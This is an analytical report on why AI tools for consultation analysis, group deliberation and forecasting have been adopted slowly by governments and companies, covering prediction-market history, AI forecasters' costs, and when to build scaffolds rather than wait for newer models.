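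Later that year, the Independent Water Commission used Consult on more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the cost as £240 for about two hours' processing, plus 22 hours of experts' time to check the results. Reviewers in the Scottish trial took a median of 23 seconds per response. Checking 50,000 responses at that speed would take about 320 hours, so the commission's experts can't have checked each one that way.

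The government also says that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison gives Consult an advantage, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. F1 scores are a fairer measure. They combine the share of assigned themes that were right with the share of right themes that were found. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

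The government says Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Experts wrote the recommendations, and staff read the consultation responses from interested organisations in full. Nothing suggests the tool affected the substance of the decision, though it may have affected the timing.

As of September 2026, Consult was running on a small number of live consultations and couldn't take new ones, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The government planned to roll it out more widely in 2027.

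### How long is the lag?

| Date | Drafting statements for small groups | Sorting public comments |
|---|---|---|
| A model could do it | 2022 (Chinchilla, with light training) | By mid-2023 |
| Prototype | November 2022 | Mid-2023 |
| Usable product | Code public in 2024, but no ready-made service | Live tests from February 2025; wider British roll-out planned for 2027 |
| Routine use | Not yet | Not before 2027 in Britain |

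For sorting, the lag starts in 2023, when Small and colleagues used language models to summarise Polis conversations. Consult's first live test came about 20 months later. If the British roll-out happens on time, the lag between ability and wide availability will have been at least three and a half years.

For small-group statements, the lag between ability and routine use is already more than four years and still growing. Part of that time went to research and publication, as DeepMind collected its data between January and August 2023 and published the results in October 2024. In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues were still describing the work researchers needed to do before public bodies could use the system for real decisions.

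Models became able to draft a statement for hundreds of people more recently, if they can at all. Gemini 1.5 could process a thousand opinions at once in 2024, but these experiments tested no group larger than five. A statement that a thousand people can accept might have almost no content, and few people could check whether it reflected what they had all written. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. Residents could check their own table's statement, but the method still needs testing.

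### What is holding these tools back?

Weak models can't be the main obstacle to institutional use. Polis worked without a language model in 2015, and the Habermas Machine ran on a model from 2022. Yet Bowling Green's two large exercises were seven years apart.

The lack of a formal role for the results explains more. British officials already have to analyse consultation responses, so Consult makes an existing job cheaper. No existing government process requires a statement from the Habermas Machine, so officials would first have to decide who takes part, what question to ask and what they must do with the answer. *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (Weinberg, 2025) recommends giving participants a formal role, for example by making their recommendations the basis for legislation, and telling them about it at the start. This criticism comes from a supporter of the programme,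 as Weinberg works with Carnegie California, one of its partners.

Procurement explains little of the delay in these cases, since British civil servants built Consult themselves and Jigsaw approached the organisers in Bowling Green. Staff time is a more plausible obstacle, because someone has to recruit participants, check the AI's work and reply to the public. But a staff shortage can also be a reason to adopt a tool that sorts comments. California's environmental agency, for example, has a backlog of public comments that nobody has examined, and the state is developing tools to help the agency.

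Unrepresentative participation weakens the case for acting on the results. Better software won't bring in people who lack the time or don't trust the government. Weinberg recommends paying participants, but limits on what public agencies can pay for hindered this in the Los Angeles pilot. Still, ordinary town hall meetings are often worse. Doug Gorman, the head of Warren County's government, told PBS that one might draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. Eight thousand volunteers are harder to dismiss, even though they aren't a random sample.

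Officials also have little evidence that these tools improve decisions. The experiments measured whether participants liked a statement and whether their views converged, and neither result shows that the resulting policy would be better. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group with false beliefs may get a well-written statement of them. The researchers also removed questions that were likely to provoke offensive comments, which a government consulting on immigration couldn't do.

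### Doubts about legitimacy

Some critics think public bodies are right to hold back. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason with one another freely. On this reading, Habermas never said that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to maximise, which data to train on and how to combine preferences already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. He and Oleart also warn that technical fixes can take the politics out of public questions and bypass the organisations that normally represent people.

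The design of the Habermas Machine gives these objections some force. Its participants never speak to each other, so they don't have to answer an opponent's argument or explain their view to someone it would hurt. The system looks for wording that they will rank highly, but people may accept the same sentence for different reasons, or because it avoids the hard part of the question. Accepting a sentence also isn't the same as consenting to a policy, especially on behalf of people who weren't in the group.

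Whoever controls the model could also manipulate people by slanting its statements, and even an honest operator might not notice that the model misreads some people. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. They tested whether slanted statements had moved people's views in the virtual assembly and found no significant effect (p = 0.15). The estimate pointed towards an effect, though, so the test can't rule out a small one.

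The researchers reply that a group statement can set out a disagreement instead of hiding it, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. They intended the system to be one part of a longer process with expert evidence and carefully chosen participants. They also see an advantage in keeping participants apart, since people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. A human facilitator could edit the machine's draft before the group sees it. That would meet part of the demand in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

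These replies are convincing when the output is a draft for people to discuss, but not when officials treat it as the public's decision. So the critics have a good case against making the Habermas Machine's output binding today. Their case against sorting comments is weaker, because officials still make the decision and can read the originals. Yet Consult has also taken years to spread, so doubts about consensus can't fully explain the slow uptake.

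A public body could test the critics' main claim by running several citizens' assemblies on the same question, with the same expert evidence and human facilitators, and giving only half of them AI drafts to work from. Six months later, it could ask members whether they still supported the result and whether they could explain the other side's reasons. Their answers would show whether the drafts had helped them deliberate or only helped them agree on a text.

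## Who wants AI forecasts and decision support enough to adopt them?

Good forecasting methods existed long before AI forecasters, and few institutions adopted them. The US government's research agencies started a dozen forecasting programmes between 2008 and 2018, according to a Lawfare article that Horowitz co-wrote. Many large companies tried internal prediction markets, in which employees trade on the outcomes of future events and the price works as a probability, but most soon stopped. If institutions respond to AI forecasts in the same way, better models alone won't get the forecasts used.

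### Companies that tried prediction markets

In autumn 2006, employees of the electronics retailer Best Buy bet on whether a new store in Shanghai would open on time that December. The New York Times reported that the price of a share in an on-time opening fell from $80 to between $40 and $50. Without such a market, a head office might have waited weeks for someone to pass on the bad news.

Corporate prediction markets were often more accurate than experts' forecasts. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. Ford's market forecast weekly car sales with a mean squared error about 25% lower than its own expert's, though the difference wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.10). The markets at the other two companies beat the estimates that experts had made when they designed the questions,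 by 27% at Google and 8% to 9% at Koch.

At least one of these forecasts influenced a decision. For six quarters in a row, Google had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees kept betting that it would fail again. An executive said at a company meeting that the poor odds had prompted management to look into the problem and change the kind of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire that quarter.

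An accurate prediction market could also be unwelcome. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or limited after it forecast trouble with a project. They suggest that managers may prefer a vaguer measure of their own performance, or may already know about the problem and not want the whole staff to know.

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, report that Hewlett-Packard's prediction market seems to have stopped when its collaboration with academics ended, and that Google's first one seems to have stopped when its main advocates left. They are much more confident that companies fail to adopt these markets than about why. One possible explanation they give is that a 20% improvement in decisions would be valuable but too small for anyone to notice.

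Google started a second prediction market in 2020. More than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions on it by the time of Alexander's *Mantic Monday*, but the employees he asked saw no evidence that executives paid it much attention. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had given one reason in an interview about the first market. The company most wanted forecasts on secret matters such as acquisitions, but anyone who saw the price would then have inside information.

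### Forecasts that intelligence analysts didn't cite

From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that its probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to the truth than those in traditional reports. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, questioned that conclusion and noted that analysts face far more pressure to answer for their judgements.

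The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one official estimated that analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total. The agencies also funded the tournament that produced the Good Judgment Project and its superforecasters, whose forecasts were even more accurate. None of the officials interviewed later knew of any attempt to use that kind of forecast in a finished report.

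Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Three obstacles came up often:

- **Bureaucratic politics (60%).** Analysts gained nothing professionally by using the forecasts, and no office had the job of putting them into reports. Some analysts may have feared a record of their mistakes.
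- **Lack of interest (56%).** Decision-makers didn't see how a probability would help them choose.
- **Doubts about accuracy (48%).** Many people didn't know how well the forecasts had done. One analyst had thought they came from bored colleagues without a real job.

Only 8% mentioned that the platforms were hard to use, and 8% that the methods were hard to understand, so a better interface probably would not have saved the market. Many interviewees thought a senior official could have saved it by demanding the forecasts, which would have given analysts a reason to supply them.

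These percentages are rough because the researchers mainly asked how to make a new forecasting programme permanent, then inferred the obstacles from the answers. Most of the interviewees also had some connection with forecasting projects. mwstory, in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, suspects that forecasters blame bureaucracy to avoid blame themselves. The writer, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, still advises enthusiastic managers against tournaments. Running one usually costs at least six figures, and players want precise questions, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date, while the manager wants to know how worried to be about North Korea.

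One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. In a simple model, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above C/L. If evacuating an embassy costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, the threshold is 5%. Raising the estimated risk from 20% to 40% wouldn't change the decision, but raising it from 3% to 8% would. Forecasters therefore need to know the threshold to tell which questions could affect the decision.

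### Would AI forecasts spread more easily?

Lukas Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, guessed that institutions would adopt AI forecasts. In his view, forecasting methods helped people, but not enough for a newcomer who used them to outcompete an experienced professional who didn't. Professionals could therefore ignore the methods, and professional cultures change slowly. But people already expect to measure AI systems with numbers, so scoring an AI's probabilities doesn't require a change of culture. He also expected AI to become so much better than human experts that institutions would have strong incentives to switch.

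*Preliminary notes on LLM forecasting and epistemics* notes that developers can build AI forecasts into other software. An insurer's system could request a probability for each unusual claim and act on it without requiring a manager to read the forecast.

Finnveden's first reason explains why developers will measure their forecasters, but it doesn't give an official any reason to read the result. The obstacles in the intelligence agencies are a better guide to what AI would change for the people receiving forecasts:

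| Obstacle | What an AI forecaster changes |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | It needs no crowd of employees, but an office still has to take responsibility for it, and its forecasts can still embarrass people |
| Lack of interest | It can explain a forecast, answer follow-up questions and compare options |
| Doubts about accuracy | Public contests provide a track record, though mostly on questions that officials didn't choose |

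AI probably helps most with lack of interest. One of the officials said readers struggled with probabilities given without the reasoning behind them. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it less likely, and that gathering human forecasters to explore every alternative is often too slow and expensive.

An AI forecaster would also ease Varian's problem, since three executives could ask it about a secret acquisition without showing the answer to thousands of employees. But it would lack the main advantage of an internal market, which is that employees know things about their own projects that aren't written down. The Best Buy forecast probably depended on such knowledge.

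### What $8 buys

In summer 2026, Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's forecaster for Astral Codex Ten. Some philanthropists had launched a project against respiratory infections, and he asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system used three subagents and took five minutes to produce a forecast of 7%, with an explanation and 212 sources. It cost $8 in credits. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The AI forecasts were in line with the superforecaster's, but all three could be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040.

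Alexander later wrote that a team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. The lower price makes forecasts worth buying for much smaller decisions. Suppose a forecast has a 1% chance of changing someone's decision. If it costs $5,000, it is worth buying only if the better decision would gain at least $500,000. If it costs $8, the gain needs to be only $800. But if the buyer also spends an hour reading and checking the forecast, and that hour is worth $100, the total cost is $108 and the gain must be at least $10,800. Most of that $108 is the reader's time, which a cheaper model won't reduce.

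Price can't have been the only obstacle to adoption before AI, because many good forecasts were free. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), by the head of FutureSearch, notes that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with little effect on institutions. But a free forecast helps only someone whose question is already on the site. A hospital manager could never get a forecast of next month's flu admissions in one city from Metaculus, and can now get one from AI for a few dollars.

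### Who pays in 2026?

Traders have the simplest reason to pay for AI forecasts. If a share that pays $1 when an event happens costs 40 cents, and a trader's forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, the trader can expect to make 10 cents per share. The trader can act without anyone's permission and soon learns whether the forecaster was any good. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but founders whose systems lost money had less reason to tell him.

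Investment firms are starting to buy related tools. AlleyWatch's *KelAI Raises $5M to Build an Autonomous Research Engine for Hedge Funds* (2026) reports that one startup already had trading signals in live use with an unnamed institutional investor. According to Asterisk, energy traders and shipping companies are the clearest beneficiaries of prediction markets on the 2026 Iran war, partly because the news media quote the odds. Companies in finance, energy and logistics had earlier shown interest in paying for human superforecasts, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*.

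Public services have shown less interest. In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID cases and vaccination, the kind of question experts had long wanted forecasts for. The markets attracted an average of only $8,000 each, and apparently no hospital system or disease agency used them. One market put the chance of German cases reaching a certain level at 3%, and Omicron pushed cases past that level a week later, so public services may have been right not to use such markets.

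Philanthropic funders have also supported the field. Open Philanthropy, for example, paid FutureSearch to develop tests of forecasting ability. Alexander thinks people concerned with AI safety would be much easier to convince than politicians, and that their grantmakers could soon use automated forecasts. But they most want forecasts of AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have predicted poorly.

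Most of the evidence that forecasts change decisions concerns personal choices. The head of FutureSearch cancelled a trip in February 2020 after reading about COVID on Metaculus, and some Google employees used the company's second prediction market to guess when they would have to return to the office. These accounts include no institution that changed a decision because of an AI forecast. Trading firms may have done so and kept quiet to protect their profits.

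Stronger evidence would be hard to collect even from a willing company. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to create prediction markets for a random selection of Google's objectives and compare the outcomes of those objectives with the rest. They calculated that Google had too few suitable objectives for the experiment to detect anything but an implausibly large effect.

### Fast uptake, slow diffusion

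Slow adoption is normal for technologies that require people to reorganise their work. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factories at first replaced a central steam engine with electric motors but kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the factory to suit the work. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

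In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption by people and organisations. They argue that each has its own speed limit, and they expect adoption to take decades in many fields because institutions change slowly.

People have taken up chatbots far faster than that. ChatGPT grew from 1 million users in 2022 to more than 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). But chatbots are easy to start using, because they run on phones people already own and people can try them without changing anyone else's work.

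OpenAI argues in its report that most of these people use only a small part of what the models can do. It measures how much reasoning text the models generate for each subscriber to the $20-a-month Plus plan, all of whom have the same access. OpenAI reports that power users, at the 95th percentile, use seven times as much as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. OpenAI's own employees use 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones use three times as much per person as those lagging behind.

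The amount of reasoning text measures the model's effort rather than the value to the user. Someone who asks for simple translations may be getting everything they need, and most products have some customers who use them far more than the typical customer does. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is an imperfect proxy. The share of users who have never tried a feature is more informative. Among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

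OpenAI has an obvious interest in the claim, and its report goes on to describe programmes it offers governments to close the gap. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI, a point the report doesn't discuss. Microsoft also sells AI, but in its *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*, technology chief Kevin Scott warns against assuming that better models will lead to fast deployment everywhere. He says he can build a prototype quickly when nothing constrains him, but most real products have to fit existing systems and rules.

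People could start using AI forecasts well before the institutions they work for do. A civil servant can ask a chatbot tonight whether a new tariff will survive in court, while the ministry spends two years deciding whether to buy a forecasting system. Asterisk predicts that chatbots will become the main way people get forecasts, because they also supply background and help work out what to do. Their forecasts would then inform many decisions without any institution formally adopting them, but nobody would be tracking how often they were right.

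### Governments

Governments face extra obstacles to adoption. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) describes slow procurement, security requirements, old computer systems and trouble hiring technical staff in the US federal government. AI forecasters also create a security problem because they search the web, and a list of their searches would show an adversary what officials were worried about. Running a forecaster on a classified network would keep officials' questions secret but cut it off from live news unless someone built a secure feed.

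The intelligence market overcame the technical obstacles and ran for a decade on a classified network. It failed when the research agency that had developed it decided that running a permanent service was outside its mandate, and no other agency took over. AI won't solve the problem of finding an agency to run such a market. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes another attempt at crowd forecasting across the agencies. Among the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed, 60% would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would treat this requirement as a formality.

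Finnveden expected so much friction with governments that he suggested improving the tools elsewhere first, though he held that view weakly. OpenAI's offers to governments in January 2026 covered education, health, skills, startups, cybersecurity and disasters. The offer closest to forecasting was a flood and drought warning system that OpenAI was still exploring with South Korea's water authority.

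The US National Hurricane Center shows that a government agency can adopt AI forecasts under the right conditions. It now uses AI models trained on weather data, not language models. Forecasting storms was already the center's job, so it didn't need to find an office to take responsibility. Its staff already compared several computer models before issuing a forecast, so they could add another without giving up the old ones. Every season they also check the forecasts against what the storms did, so they learn how far to trust each model.

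A few policy questions come up as regularly as hurricanes. An interior ministry that has to estimate asylum applications every quarter could run an AI forecast beside its own for two years and compare the errors. It would have only eight results by then, enough to identify a bad forecaster but probably not to tell which of two good ones is better.

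## When is it better to wait for the next model than to build now?

A team with willing users may still hesitate to build a tool for them, because the scaffold could take months to write and a new model might do the same job from a plain request soon afterwards. In that case, the team could have got much the same result by waiting.

### How long does a scaffold stay ahead?

A scaffold's useful life is roughly its lead over plain models minus the time it takes to build. Metaculus estimated that good forecasting scaffolds lead by about nine months, by comparing their margin over simple bots with the pace at which models improve. If a team takes three months to build one, plain models catch up six months after it is finished. After correcting for luck among the top bots, the lead could be as short as three months, in which case plain models catch up the day the scaffold is finished.

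A better tool can still be worth building for six months of use. If the work costs $30,000, it pays off when the tool is worth more than $5,000 a month to its users during that time.

This calculation assumes that the team keeps the same model inside the scaffold. If the team can swap in each new model and the scaffold adds as much as before, the tool stays nine months ahead as long as someone maintains it. But if the scaffold only makes up for a weakness that the next model doesn't have, the lead could vanish when that model comes out.

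### The bitter lesson

People who advise waiting often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of more computing power are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off. The breakthroughs came from people who let computers search and learn on a larger scale.

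Most computer chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, systems with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton attributes this pattern to researchers planning as if computing power were fixed, although it becomes far cheaper in only slightly more time than a typical project takes.

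Sutton's description fits some scaffolds better than others. A scaffold has a human theory of forecasting built into it if it makes a model list the arguments on each side, estimate how often similar events happen and then adjust the figure. One that runs the model 50 times and picks the best answer mostly uses more computing power, which is closer to what Sutton recommends. His lesson doesn't apply to access, since more computing power doesn't let a model read a document it can't open. He also grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and a tool's users may care only about the short term.

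### Which parts of a scaffold last?

In March 2026 a developer at Anthropic described removing parts of a scaffold for building whole applications after two new models made them unnecessary. An earlier version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as it neared the limit on how much text it could hold. The scaffold periodically stopped the model and started a fresh agent with written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the developer removed the restarts. The scaffold still divided jobs into sprints of one feature each. Opus 4.6 could work coherently for more than two hours without the sprints, so the developer removed them too.

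The developer kept two other parts. A planner turned a one-line request into a full specification, and without it the model built applications with fewer features. A separate checker clicked through the application as a user would. With Opus 4.6 it ran only after the model had finished building, not after every sprint, but it still caught serious gaps. In a music program, for example, it found that the record button captured no sound. The developer concluded that the checker is worth its cost only on tasks the current model can't do reliably alone.

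This is one developer's experience with a few programs. It also shows how hard it is to guess which parts of a scaffold matter. An earlier attempt to simplify the scaffold by cutting many parts at once made the results worse, and the developer learned what each part contributed only by removing them one at a time.

Forecasters have had similar experiences. Metaculus published advice from 37 people who entered bots in its Spring 2026 tournament. One started with 13 model roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several analysts, but found that two models worked about as well for less money, and that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 had a more measurable effect than any change to the prompts. Another spent a lot of time tuning prompts, then upgraded the model and wished the time had gone into research, because many of the bot's mistakes came from missing the latest figure. A third came 20th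 in the fall with a simple bot, then added several layers and dropped to about 63rd. Stronger competition may explain some of the drop, and so may a new rule that stopped the bot from forecasting when it had found too little information.

The surveys of bot makers are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Among Fall 2025 prize winners, score correlated with limiting how extreme a forecast could be (0.48) and with carefully calculating base rates, or how often similar events happen (0.38). In Metaculus's spring survey, which also covered bots that won nothing, the same correlations were −0.03 and 0.02. These features may no longer have helped newer models, or the fall results may have been luck. The scaffold features most strongly linked to high scores in the spring were checking similar questions and markets (0.34) and collecting text directly from web pages (0.33), both of which give the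 model information it lacks. But neither correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Data access has lasted best. In summer 2026, research agents still needed a university login to reach many journal articles.

Other parts move from the scaffold into the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 filter the output of its own tools raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, from 45.3% to 61.6%. A toolmaker might no longer need a hand-written filter, but the model still needs software to run its searches and return the results. Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, expects that the "language models" people use in the near future will be what we now call scaffolds. If he is right, scaffolds will remain useful, but AI companies may supply many of the parts that toolmakers now write.

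### When does waiting save time?

Even a tool that will last might be quicker to build later, with help from better models. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, works out when a researcher with a very long calculation would finish sooner by taking time off and then buying a faster computer.

Suppose a job would take N months at today's speed, and the available speed doubles every D months. Someone who waits s months before starting will finish after

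s + N × 2^(−s/D) months.

Each month of a short wait shortens the job by about N × ln 2/D months. Waiting therefore pays only if that is more than one month, which means that N must be greater than D/ln 2. For computers, whose speed at a given price doubled every 18 months, the threshold was 26 months. For a longer job, the best wait is

(D/ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2/D) months,

and the job then takes exactly D/ln 2 months to complete.

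Suppose that every six months, better AI models double the speed at which a team can build a tool. The threshold is then 8.7 months. A team with a 12-month job would finish soonest by waiting 2.8 months and then working for 8.7, but this saves only half a month compared with starting at once. The table shows how the best choice changes with the length of the job and the pace of improvement.

| Length of the job today | Speed doubles every 12 months | Speed doubles every 6 months | Speed doubles every 3 months |
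|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Start now | Start now | Start now |
| 12 months | Start now | Wait 2.8 months, save 0.5 | Wait 4.4 months, save 3.3 |
| 24 months | Wait 5.7 months, save 1.0 | Wait 8.8 months, save 6.5 | Wait 7.4 months, save 12.3 |

These figures are too favourable to waiting, because they are calculated as if better models speed up the whole job. If half of a 12-month job is spent interviewing users and waiting for test forecasts to resolve, better models shorten only the other six months. Those six months are below the 8.7-month threshold, so the team should start now.

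The astronomers also assumed that a researcher buys one computer and keeps it to the end, but a software team can change models halfway through. A reader made this point in a comment on *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, a January 2024 One Useful Thing essay that applies the idea to AI. Unlike travellers in a slow spaceship, who can't fit a faster engine invented after they left, a team can adopt a new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem.

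This changes the answer completely. If the team's speed keeps doubling every six months while it works, the job takes

(D/ln 2) × ln(1 + N × ln 2/D) months.

A 12-month job started today would then take 7.5 months, and starting later would only make it finish later. In practice, switching models takes some work and can go wrong. One Metaculus entrant moved to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the spring season and blamed the new model's overconfidence for a poor result.

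### What the calculations leave out

Both calculations leave out what a team learns by building. FutureSearch calls live forecasting the slowest feedback loop in AI, because a developer who changes a prompt today won't know whether it helped until the questions resolve months later. A better model can't make the questions resolve sooner, so a team that waits six months for one will also be six months behind in learning which of its ideas work.

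Running a tool also produces data that nobody can collect afterwards. To test a new version of a forecasting bot fairly on last season's questions, its maker needs a record of the information the bot had at the time. A tool with real users collects their requests, and OpenAI used requests like these to train InstructGPT. A forecaster that starts early has a longer track record to show cautious buyers.

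Some answers are valuable only if they come before a deadline. If a health ministry has to order flu vaccines in May, it can use a modest forecasting tool that is ready in April but not an excellent one that arrives in July.

Ethan Mollick, who wrote the essay in One Useful Thing, spent years building games that teach business skills, and software to make such games easier to create. After GPT-4 came out, prompts alone could do much of what the software had done, and he concluded that he could have waited. But he also says he could never have got an AI model to help build a game without first learning to build games himself.

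### How cheap can building be?

Building a good forecasting bot can take far less than three months. Metaculus reported almost no correlation (r = 0.08) between the development time entrants reported and their scores in the Fall 2025 tournament. Some of the top ten bots took under 40 hours to build, while others took more than four months of full-time work. Anyone can set up Metaculus's template bot in under an hour.

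Hobbyists have also kept up with companies. Metaculus reports that the three best outside bot makers in the second quarter of 2025 were hobbyists or students, just ahead of the start-ups, and that hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in Spring 2026.

Some effort is still necessary. Most of the Fall 2025 entrants who won nothing had spent very little time, and every respondent who had put in at least 80 hours won prize money. In the spring, the correlation between hours and score was higher, at 0.32, though again not significant after correction. With only about 40 answers in each survey, the fall figure is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.39, so the two results don't conflict. Only prize winners had to answer the spring survey, which may have distorted the spring correlation.

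If a scaffold takes 40 hours of work costing $4,000 and has a nine-month lead, nearly all of that lead is left when the work is done. The bot then pays for itself if it is worth about $460 a month to its users, plus running costs, which can be low. The 15 best prize winners in the fall survey spent about $1.40 per question, or roughly $420 for a season of 300 questions. But one spring entrant added an expensive reasoning model that used up the day's budget in about four questions, and the bot answered 50% to every question after that.

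Early work can also remain useful as models improve. A bot called pgodzinai did very well in Metaculus's tournament in late 2024, although its maker had built its many layers in under 40 hours. It came 7th of 173 in Spring 2026. The maker has probably changed it a lot since 2024, but upgrading a working bot is easier than starting again.

However, a tournament bot is much simpler than a product. It receives a precisely worded question from other software and returns a probability. A tool for an organisation also needs an interface, databases, a billing system and someone to repair it when a news site changes its layout. Users may settle on one or two tools and ignore the rest, so a small team could do all this work and still have no customers.

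Forecasting contests don't pay enough to cover these costs. The Spring 2026 prize pool of $50,000 attracted 111 outside bots, or about $450 per bot. Small prizes can therefore get people to build good prototypes, though companies such as Mantic and Preseen probably enter more for the reputation than for the money. Metaculus now considers fitting forecasts into products a bigger obstacle than accuracy. It suggests, for example, a bot that adds forecasts to a team's chat, or a spreadsheet add-in that supplies probabilities for financial plans.

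### Work that better models won't replace

Lukas Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, expected much of the work that quickly improves AI forecasters to stop mattering after a couple of years. General methods would overtake it, as Sutton had described, or companies with far more money would do the same thing better. He proposed three guidelines for choosing work that lasts:

- Inform the people who can influence how AI is used for forecasting and analysis, especially in AI companies and governments.
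- Use computing power instead of building in human knowledge.
- Avoid building what others will build better, such as agents that can work for longer or operate ordinary websites.

Software that writes and resolves forecasting questions fits these guidelines because it turns computing power into data for training and testing. In 2024 Finnveden worried that models might not do this easily until the next generation. A year later, Chandak and colleagues had a model write about 745,000 questions, so waiting a year probably did this project little harm.

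Other work has to be done before the next model is trained. For example, Finnveden wants to test long-range forecasts using models that know only old texts. A developer could produce a series of these by training one model on texts in the order people wrote them and saving copies along the way. But it would have to choose that order before starting an expensive training run, after checking in small trials that it doesn't make the model worse. Someone also has to work out how to date old web pages reliably, which has proved surprisingly difficult.

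Finnveden also recommends experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth when the answer is hard to check. These experiments need human participants, so they would still be necessary with a better model.

He still sees some value in tools that soon become obsolete. The people who build them may learn to improve later models faster, and an early demonstration may persuade a government or an AI company to invest, even if none of its methods work with the next model.

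The guideline about avoiding competition is the hardest to follow, because builders have to predict what AI companies will do. Finnveden was right that the companies would put great effort into general agents, but the tournaments show that small teams were still adding a good deal to the companies' models in 2026. He also expected future forecasters to drop fixed steps, such as always calculating a base rate, and use the same techniques more flexibly. Bot makers' experience with this is mixed. One spring entrant said the biggest improvement came from letting the model adjust a base rate only within limits, while another did well by giving a general agent many tools and very little scaffolding.

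### Do builders wait?

Some people in the industry have advised waiting. Mollick reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apparently told a group of entrepreneurs in January 2024 that building around GPT-4's limitations would be a mistake, because GPT-5 would fix most of them. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so a founder who took this literally would have waited 19 months. OpenAI itself didn't wait for GPT-5 and launched deep research in February 2025 on a version of o3. In *Smart laziness*, the developer xendo makes a case similar to Altman's, arguing that people who invest heavily in AI too early spend their time on software that only works around the current models' weaknesses.

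These statements are evidence of what people believe, not of what builders do. Altman also had an interest in persuading founders that his next model would be worth waiting for.

Most builders in Metaculus's tournaments didn't wait, although they had good reason to. A one-prompt bot had beaten almost all the outside entrants in mid-2025, yet 111 outside bots entered in Spring 2026. But the tournaments attract people who enjoy building bots, and they have no record of those who waited instead of entering.

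## Will models that build their own scaffolds close the gap?

In most of these cases, part of the lag was the time people spent writing software around a model. If models could write that software, a tool might appear within days of the model it depends on. Models already do some of this work, in three ways.

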